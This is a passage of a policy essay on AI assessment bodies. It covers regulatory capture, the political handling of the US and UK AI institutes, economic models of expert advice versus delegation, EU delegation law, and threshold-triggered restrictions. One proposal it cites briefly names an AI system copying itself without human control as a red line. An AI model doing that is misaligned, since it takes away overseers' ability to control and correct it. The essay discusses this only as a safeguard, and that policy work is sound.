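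Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains from regulation, from strong capture, where it would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. In the earlier example of a thousand AI models, acting on every alarm brought a net benefit of $572 billion. If companies talked the assessors out of half the alarms, real and false alike, the body would be weakly captured, and the benefit would fall to $286 billion. If a leading company got the body to raise alarms only about its rivals' harmless models, the capture would be strong, because the public would lose from the delays and gain nothing.

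Governments and schools of thought can bias an assessment body, as industry can. A government may want findings that suit its programme. Elected ministers are entitled to decide what a public institute studies, but they are more open to criticism when they change or hide its findings. A school of thought can dominate a body whose members all make the same assumptions. Carpenter and Moss's test would usually miss this, because the experts may be sincere and nobody has to intend the result.

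### What have researchers found in AI policy?

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They didn't contact anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern.

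Interviewees most often mentioned influence over which questions policymakers ask (15 interviews), followed by direct lobbying (13), influence through academics (10) and control of information (9). These numbers record what a small group of mostly American experts noticed before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so they can't show which methods work best.

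A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), is more alarming. The researchers drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common patterns included claims that regulation stifles innovation, and companies breaking laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

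The count is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but weaker evidence that they succeed. A company that complains about red tape can fit one of the patterns even if its complaint is fair or legislators ignore it. Carpenter and Moss would also want to see a change in policy and a link between that change and the company's efforts.

### How can influence reach the assessors?

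The most visible route to capture is membership. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, four of the UN panel's forty experts have their main jobs at large US technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Four people can't outvote thirty-six, but they would matter more if the panel insisted on consensus. Removing them wouldn't end the industry's influence, because companies fund much of the world's AI research and supply the computing power that many academics need.

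Money can also influence assessors who never join a company. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that evaluators can become less informative when they depend on revenue from the companies they evaluate. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid for their own ratings. The paper also simulates an AI market with captured evaluators. In runs that used language models, one provider gained about eight percentage points of market share while putting slightly less into safety. But these results didn't match those from a simpler version of the simulation, so they are little help in predicting what a real market would do.

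The influence of financial ties is hard to separate from that of shared beliefs. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a senior Biden White House adviser and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, which some people called a conflict of interest. But the staff might have favoured those policies anyway because they took the dangers of AI seriously. The ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they don't show that money changed anyone's advice.

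Assessors also need access to models. The American institute had completed more than forty evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often gave the institute versions with weaker safeguards so that it could test for dangerous abilities. This cooperation is valuable, and no outsider could easily replace it. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that institutes without legal powers depend on the industry's goodwill, which may make them reluctant to support tougher enforcement. Even a friendly company can limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's assessment.

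Finally, a company can influence which questions are assessed without changing the answers. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else involved. Others may then struggle to ask whether a product should exist. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that policymakers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, partly because interest groups compete to set priorities. These groups include think tanks, charities and academics as well as the AI industry.

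### Political control in Washington and London

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed its job. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The center would test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These two duties can conflict, because the center's tests may produce evidence that supports the foreign rules it has to help companies resist.

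The changes in leadership were more abrupt. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Concern about a director's recent employer is reasonable, but the time to raise it is before hiring him. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

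In June officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. The officials worried that criminals or hostile states could misuse advanced models. An executive order that month assigned other agencies to test models' cyber capabilities in secret, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

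Secrecy also creates security risks. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator asks the White House to let the center publish again where possible. He points out that its public research exposed serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so American businesses could avoid them.

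By November the government had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hoped the connection would bring the center more attention and money. The published accounts don't show that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell without public reports.

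Britain's changes were milder. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. According to Fortune (2025), the government said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasts the focus on security with the institute's original aim of exploring all the risks.

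Computer Weekly reports that the government announced the new name alongside a partnership with Anthropic. The timing isn't evidence that Anthropic asked for the narrower remit, though it may look suspicious. The institute kept weapons and cyberattacks in its remit, and these are the subjects most likely to hurt the industry because they could force a company to hold back a model. The change is better understood as a minister choosing priorities. Still, people who worry about biased AI lost a public investigator, and the government didn't need Parliament's approval to make the change.

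### Does the UN panel's neutral wording protect developers?

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI reflects a political choice. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped the phrase in 2023. The EU's AI Act also omits the phrase but says that AI systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel's preliminary report describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", and its definition mentions neither designers nor objectives.

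Salvaggio thinks this wording makes AI seem to act by itself, so that policymakers forget the companies behind it. He partly blames a school of thought associated with Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival by acting in ways its designers don't expect. In Salvaggio's view, such warnings also serve the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

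The panel's approach is defensible. A definition that covers many kinds of system will last longer than one tied to current designs, and the panel has to write for governments that disagree about who should regulate whom. The same preliminary report says that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, as Salvaggio acknowledges. The panel's later brief on the Hugging Face breach criticised poor cybersecurity and current training methods, both of which developers control.

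Salvaggio's evidence shows that the wording changed, but not that companies caused the change or that it made any government more lenient. The OECD had also dropped "human-defined" before the panel existed. His criticism would matter more if the panel's findings were binding, because a legal duty needs somebody to carry it out, while a report can describe a danger without naming anyone. Legislators who copied the panel's definition into a law would have to add a reference to developers.

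### Does power attract pressure?

Suppose that acting on a warning would delay a new model and cost its maker $2 billion. The warning would cost the company $400 million on average if ministers act on one warning in five, and the full $2 billion if warnings are binding. Lobbying that made a warning ten percentage points less likely would therefore be worth $40 million under the advisory system and $200 million under the binding one.

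Binding force would also change whom the company lobbies. The company can let an advisory warning appear and then persuade the minister to ignore it. When a finding is binding, the company has to persuade the experts, challenge them in court or get the law changed. Experts are often poorly prepared for this pressure, because they don't have a minister's staff and may hope to work in the industry one day.

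One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected more staff to move between government and AI companies once an agency's interpretation of a single line of law could determine whether a company succeeded or failed. The interviewee compared the likely scale to that in the defence industry. There is some evidence of similar pressure in American fisheries, where Congress paid for a new count of red snapper after scientists' advice became a legal ceiling on catches. But no AI assessment body has yet had the power to stop a release, so for AI this part of the argument is still a prediction.

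In the nearest AI case, the Commerce Department used its export powers in June 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned the department that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes how Anthropic dismissed a report from Amazon and disputed the claim that it had refused to fix the problem.

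This shows how useful a binding power can be to a company with information about a competitor. It doesn't show capture, because the loophole may have been real and the warning may have served the public. Amazon's motives are also hard to guess, since it sells its own AI models but has invested heavily in Anthropic.

The main reply is that politicians and companies steer advisory bodies too. CAISI had no power over companies, but that didn't protect its leadership or its right to publish. The US government also dismissed both environmental advisers whose advice it could ignore and the air quality advisers whose advice it had to answer. Keeping findings advisory may reduce pressure from companies, but it gives little protection against a government that finds the experts inconvenient.

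Legal force also creates ways to resist pressure. A binding finding usually needs a written record, and the company it affects can appeal. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes that elected politicians have passed. A law requiring assessors to report any model above a certain danger level would give outsiders such a standard. If the assessors ignored evidence that a model had crossed that level, critics could point to the breach. Proving that an institute has strayed from its purpose is much harder when a minister can change that purpose in a press release.

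But court review is itself biased toward companies. A company that receives a warning can challenge it and afford lawyers. If the assessors quietly decide not to issue one, the people at risk may never find out. Legally requiring assessors to publish decisions not to warn would help, but courts would still be slow.

Parliament could also give a purely advisory body several of these protections, such as a fixed mandate, secure terms and a duty to publish. Such protections are more likely when findings are binding, because companies demand fair procedures when they have something to lose. The worst combination would be binding findings from an institute under a minister's control, because companies would have more reason to press for a change and would need to persuade only the minister.

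### What would the safeguards cost?

Capture isn't inevitable. Carpenter and Moss's contributors studied agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation and found that various limits and checks had kept industry influence far from complete. Most of this evidence comes from older American industries, so it shows more clearly that safeguards can work than which ones an AI body needs.

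Rules on conflicts of interest are the easiest to copy. The EU filled sixty seats on its scientific panel while barring employees of AI providers, so a ban doesn't make recruitment impossible. But it excludes some expertise, because the people who best understand an unreleased model usually work for its developer. The Montreal Protocol's panels benefited from industry members who knew which chemicals companies could replace. An AI body could take evidence from company engineers while keeping them out of the decision.

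Members of an assessment body can deal with many financial ties by disclosing them and withdrawing from particular cases. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, and calls for more research on them. Choosing members who disagree would probably reveal some hidden assumptions. But it would also slow the work, and a report that records every disagreement is harder for a minister to use.

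The same paper recommends requiring companies to share the information evaluators need, and letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. A company then couldn't pass a test by withholding its records, and under a binding rule it might have to wait to release its model until it produced them. This would remove much of the advantage of secrecy, but it could also delay a harmless model from a small company with poor records.

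Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, which would reduce the need for favours from companies. The funding has to cover expensive tests and salaries for people who could earn far more in industry. An institute with $10 million a year will probably have to borrow staff and computing power, even if its rules require independence.

The American experience also supports putting the mandate, the experts' terms and the duty to publish in a statute. Cross-party control has given the German parliament's technology office similar protection, although its studies take years. A statute would make it harder for a government to silence the experts, but also harder to remove bad ones or move the institute quickly to a new danger. Publication could be delayed when details would help an attacker, but someone outside the government, such as a judge or a cross-party committee, would need to be able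 to see the full report and decide when secrecy was no longer needed.

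## When should elected politicians hand the decision to experts?

When delay is dangerous and experts want roughly what the public wants, elected politicians have good reason to let the experts decide. Politicians should first settle how much risk to accept, because that is a question of values. In the standard economic model of advice, handing over the decision is the better choice more often than one might expect, but the model leaves out elections and assumes that ministers never put things off. Under several proposals for AI, politicians would choose a threshold and a response in advance, and experts would report whether an AI model has reached the threshold.

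### Would binding rules prevent delay?

The case for binding rules has three premises: clear evidence of a danger may come too late, politicians put off costly action even when they meant to take it, and a rule they agreed on in advance removes the temptation to delay.

Waiting for clear evidence is risky for some kinds of harm. For example, proof that a model helps novices build biological weapons might come only from an attack. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* describes a related argument made in 2026. The workers think AI may soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control it. They want governments to develop ways of slowing AI before anyone needs them, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause.

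This is a reason to act early, but ministers can act early too. If the evidence is too weak to persuade a minister, it may also be too weak to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Legislators could require action whenever a company can't rule out the danger, but they would have to accept more false alarms.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even well-meaning policymakers who look beyond the next election can do badly if they make the best choice at every moment. Their example is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. Once houses stand there, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build the houses. A law against building would have saved the cost of the houses, dams and levees.

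The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on safeguards that would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. The company releases the model without them, and hospitals and banks come to depend on it. Withdrawing it would now cost $20 billion, so a sensible government leaves it on the market. Because the company can foresee this, it has little reason to pay for the safeguards. If a law made withdrawal certain, the company would pay the $1 billion, provided it stood to lose more than that, and the government would never have to withdraw anything. Better advice wouldn't solve this, because an honest expert would also tell the government to leave the model on the market once hospitals depended on it.

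Economists have since applied this reasoning to taxes and bank regulation, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*. But Kydland and Prescott's paper also gives opponents of AI triggers an argument. They wanted economists to compare rules in theory and choose one that worked well, but they thought nobody yet had a tested theory of economic fluctuations. Until someone did, they preferred steady policies to active management. There is no tested theory of how AI companies would respond to a trigger either. A badly chosen trigger could lead them to rush to release models before the rule took effect, or to avoid tests that might set it off.

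In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed that instead of writing a rule, a country appoint a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than the public does. He showed that the country can gain by doing this. The banker should still give some weight to jobs, because otherwise she would handle a large economic shock badly. By the same logic, perhaps an AI regulator should be more cautious than the average voter but still accept a small risk if the benefit is large enough.

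The last premise, that a rule removes the temptation, is the weakest because it is true only if the rule is hard to change. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could write economic rules that took effect only after two years, with exceptions for emergencies. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice a breach. AI companies' own policies have no such delay. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its scaling policy in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a justification. A statute is harder to rewrite, but Congress still cancelled most of the spending cuts that its deficit laws called for. Agreeing on a rule in advance therefore makes it slower and more embarrassing for politicians to give in, but does not prevent them from doing so.

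### Who should make the value judgements?

Opponents of binding rules argue that every threshold contains a value judgement, that voters can't remove experts, and that rigid rules fail in cases nobody foresaw.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

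Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability, such as the 15% in the earlier example, and let politicians decide what to do. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports 15% has accepted that the evidence supports that figure. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely. An AI tester makes a similar choice when she decides whether a half-correct answer about a virus counts as serious help.

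Politicians can make the biggest of these judgements themselves by choosing the threshold, and they can tell assessors how to treat doubtful cases. Some value judgements will stay hidden in the estimate, but that is also true of advisory estimates. A minister who reads "15%" relies on the same doubtful answers and the same choice of tests. Rudner and Douglas therefore give a strong reason for assessors to disclose their choices, but a reason against binding force only if ministers would notice the hidden judgements and correct for them. Most ministers have neither the time nor the training to do so.

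The complaint that voters can't remove experts is harder to answer. In a judgment quoted by the law lecturer Marios Costa, the EU's courts held that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Voters can't remove judges or central bankers either, but they can remove the legislators who gave those officials their powers. This check is weaker for an old rule, because the legislators who wrote it may have retired by the time it stops a product that people want. If the current parliament can override the experts' finding in a recorded vote, voters can hold its members responsible for the decision.

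Leaving the decision with politicians doesn't guarantee much democratic control either. US officials and company executives negotiated the White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023 without public deliberation or a vote in Congress, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. If governments do nothing, company executives, whom voters can't remove, decide what is safe enough.

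The history of computing thresholds supports the objection about unforeseen cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations does not count inference, the computing a model uses to answer a question. A developer can stay below the threshold and still get advanced abilities by giving a smaller model much more computing power for each answer, or by building on parts of existing models. The paper recommends keeping such thresholds as a first screen but not relying on them to govern a model after training.

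Legislators can add an escape clause for surprises, but this brings back the flood-plain problem. If companies expect parliament to excuse them, they may skip the safeguards, and parliament may then find the rule too disruptive to enforce. An escape clause has to be available in a real emergency but unpleasant enough to use that companies don't count on it.

### What does the standard model of advice show?

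Economists have a simple model of when to listen to experts and when to let them decide. Suppose the right level of restriction on AI lies somewhere between 0 (no restrictions) and 1 (a complete ban), and every level is equally likely to be right. An expert knows the right level, but the minister doesn't. The harm from a mistake is the square of its size, so a level that is wrong by 0.2 causes a harm of 0.04. The expert is biased and always wants a level that is higher than the right one by an amount b.

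If the minister lets the expert decide, every decision is wrong by the expert's bias, b, and the loss is b². If the minister only asks for advice, she can't take a precise answer at face value. With a bias of 0.1, an expert who expected to be believed would say 0.5 when the right level was 0.4. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an expert can credibly report only which of several ranges the right level lies in.

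With a bias of 0.1, the expert can credibly report at most two ranges, below 0.3 and above 0.3. The minister then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right level is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is halfway between the minister's two choices, so she gains nothing by lying about the range. But the minister's decision can be wrong by up to 0.35, even though the expert knows the right level.

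If N is the largest number of ranges the expert can credibly distinguish, the average costs are:

Advice: 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

Delegation: b²

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the formula for advice. N is 2 when the bias is between 1/12 and 1/4. When the bias is above 1/4, N is 1, which means the expert can't credibly say anything. The last column of the table adds a third option, in which the expert decides but can't go above a ceiling.

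| Expert's bias (b) | Ranges (N) | Cost of advice | Cost of delegation | Cost of delegation with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.1, the loss from advice is three times the loss from delegation, because vague advice does more damage than the expert's slight bias. At 0.3, advice is slightly better, but only because the minister ignores the expert and chooses 0.5. Delegation beats advice in this model whenever the advice carries any information, because the second part of the formula for advice is at least b², the loss from delegation, if N is 2 or more. Advice is better only when the bias exceeds about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a similar but more general conclusion, that a decision-maker should delegate unless the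 conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty.

The ceiling does better than both. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that if the expert's bias, b, is at most a half, the best binding rule lets her choose any level up to 1 − b. With a bias of 0.3, she can choose anything up to 0.7. She can still use her knowledge when light restrictions are right, but she can't choose extreme ones. The average loss is b² − 4b³/3. Non-binding advice would do worse even if an ideal neutral mediator passed on the expert's information, with an average loss of 0.030 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.070 at 0.3. If the experts favoured the industry instead, politicians could set a floor, and the calculation would be the same.

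In the model, politicians lose a lot of information when they discount what experts tell them, and it can be better to let slightly biased experts decide within limits. But politicians can set those limits well only if they have some idea of how biased the experts are. Jain and Roy find that a decision-maker who has committed to such a rule gains most from news that the conflict of interest is large, because she then knows when to take the expert's freedom away. This is another argument for disclosing assessors' ties to companies and campaign groups.

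The model leaves out much of what matters in politics. Its minister wants the right level and acts at once, so the model omits the delay that binding rules are meant to prevent. It also assigns no value to a decision being democratic. It has only one expert, whereas a real minister can consult others or read the published evidence, and doing so makes advice more useful.

The expert in the model also starts out knowing everything. Deimen and Szalay (2017) instead let experts choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision studies what matters to him. In some situations, an adviser has reason to gather information that is as useful to the decision-maker as to himself, and advice can then work better than delegation. An AI assessment body that could order restrictions might similarly neglect the benefits of the models it tests.

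Finally, restrictions in the model vary on a sliding scale, whereas many AI decisions are yes or no, such as whether to withhold an AI system from release. For these decisions, advice and delegation lead to the same result if the minister trusts the expert enough to follow her recommendation every time.

### What does the law allow?

In Britain, no Parliament can bind its successors, so a new majority could repeal an AI trigger as easily as the old one passed it. It could also repeal any rule that delayed such changes for two years. Countries with written constitutions can make some rules harder to change, but a constitution is poorly suited to holding a test score that may be out of date within months. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling on the 1985 deficit law stops Congress from giving the power to carry out such a trigger to officials it can remove.

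European law limits which decisions EU institutions can delegate. In the 1950s the authority that ran Europe's coal and steel market let outside bodies manage a financial scheme for scrap metal. The company Meroni challenged this, and in 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that the authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that courts could review against objective criteria. *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) quotes the court's reason for excluding wide discretion, which is that delegating it "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility". In 1981 the court added that outside bodies couldn't adopt acts with the force of law.

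The court relaxed this doctrine in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had given its markets agency, ESMA, the power to restrict short selling (betting that prices will fall). According to Solicitors Journal's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, ESMA could do this only if something threatened the orderly working of markets or financial stability, and national authorities hadn't dealt with it. The restrictions lapse after three months unless ESMA renews them. Britain argued that the power was too broad, but the court disagreed. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, explains that the court accepted some discretion because the law set specific conditions, judges could review the decisions and the task required a high level of expertise.

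A later case makes the position less clear. In 2017 the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, decided to sell Banco Popular to Banco Santander, and the European Commission approved the sale. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the technical and discretionary parts of such a decision were "inextricably linked", and that investors had to challenge the Commission's approval rather than the Board's decision. Simoncini concludes that EU law now has two models, one in which an agency acts alone under strict conditions and another in which it shares responsibility with the Commission. It isn't clear when each applies. She wants the court to stop separating political from technical powers, because complex technical assessments "are not neutral". Her argument is close to Rudner's, but she would let agencies use some discretion once legislators have made the main policy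 choices.

A law that let EU experts stop any AI model they considered unsafe would probably give them too much discretion. A law that specified the test, the score and a temporary response would be much safer, especially if the Commission had to approve each restriction. But the Commission's approval could become a formality. A lower court let the Commission approve the Banco Popular decision by referring to the Board's reasons, and a critic cited by Simoncini objected that nobody could then tell whether the Commission had used its own judgement.

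Experts can also gain power without formal delegation. EU agencies publish non-binding guidelines, but those who depart from them may have to explain why and may be publicly named. The aviation industry treats the EU aviation agency's technical specifications as binding, even though they don't have the force of law. A comply-or-explain rule could give an AI body similar influence. But companies have fewer ways to challenge guidance in court than a binding order, although EU judges have started to review some guidelines.

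### How could politicians and experts divide the decision?

Suppose parliament passes a law about models that might help people build biological weapons. The law names a test and a score, and requires the government to restrict any model that reaches the score to vetted customers for sixty days. The assessment body runs the test, and if it reports that the model has reached the score, the restriction starts immediately. Parliament can lift it early in a recorded vote, and the whole law expires after three years unless parliament renews it.

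Under this law, politicians vote before the experts report, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members vote afterwards. The politicians make the main value judgement before anyone knows which company will suffer, which should make lobbying less intense. The experts still make smaller judgements, but they can't choose the penalty. A company hit by a false alarm loses sixty days of sales rather than the product, so lawmakers can accept more false alarms than they could with a permanent ban.

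A temporary restriction works only if the danger is also reversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, so the test for such models has to come before release. The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers drew a similar distinction in November 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they said lower-risk uses of AI could move faster but deployments that are hard to reverse need stronger testing.

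The override can also make decisions worse. Dessein found that a decision-maker who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One likely reason is that experts who fear a veto adjust their proposals to avoid it. A recorded vote of the whole parliament should cause less of this than a minister's private veto, because politicians would find the vote harder to use.

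An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a threshold that may be outdated. But it also reverses the advantage that the trigger gave supporters, because they now need a majority to renew the law, whereas before only opponents needed one, to override a finding. A company that expects the law to lapse may wait until it does. Parliament could reduce this risk by voting on renewal a year early, which would give supporters time to try again if they lost.

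Several proposals for AI include parts of this design. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) favours the "if-then commitments" in companies' safety frameworks, because they settle who will act and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. It recommends that governments harmonise, verify and enforce these commitments, since companies' thresholds differ considerably and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes red lines that no system may cross, such as copying itself without human control. Developers would have to show national authorities that their systems won't cross them. It also proposes early-warning thresholds below the red lines, which would give a government time for a mild first response.

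Other proposals are stricter. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests legal limits on how independently AI agents can act, with "mandatory hard stops" on developing or deploying anything that exceeds them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that in October 2025 hundreds of scientists, politicians and others signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Scientists and the public would in effect each have a veto, but the government would still need some way to decide when a consensus exists.

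Some objections apply to thresholds themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp line. It still regards thresholds as a standard tool and asks policymakers to make practical compromises between what matters and what they can measure. A rule that tightened in several steps would answer much of this objection.

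The Decoder reports that critics see talk of existential danger as exaggerated or even strategic, and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Dario Amodei for warning about AI while building it. In the terms of the economic model, these critics think the experts' bias is large. If they are right, politicians should let experts order only modest measures, such as extra testing or a short delay. The Trump administration instead rejects international control of AI, whoever the experts are. A better division of work between experts and politicians wouldn't answer that objection, but a national law would avoid it.
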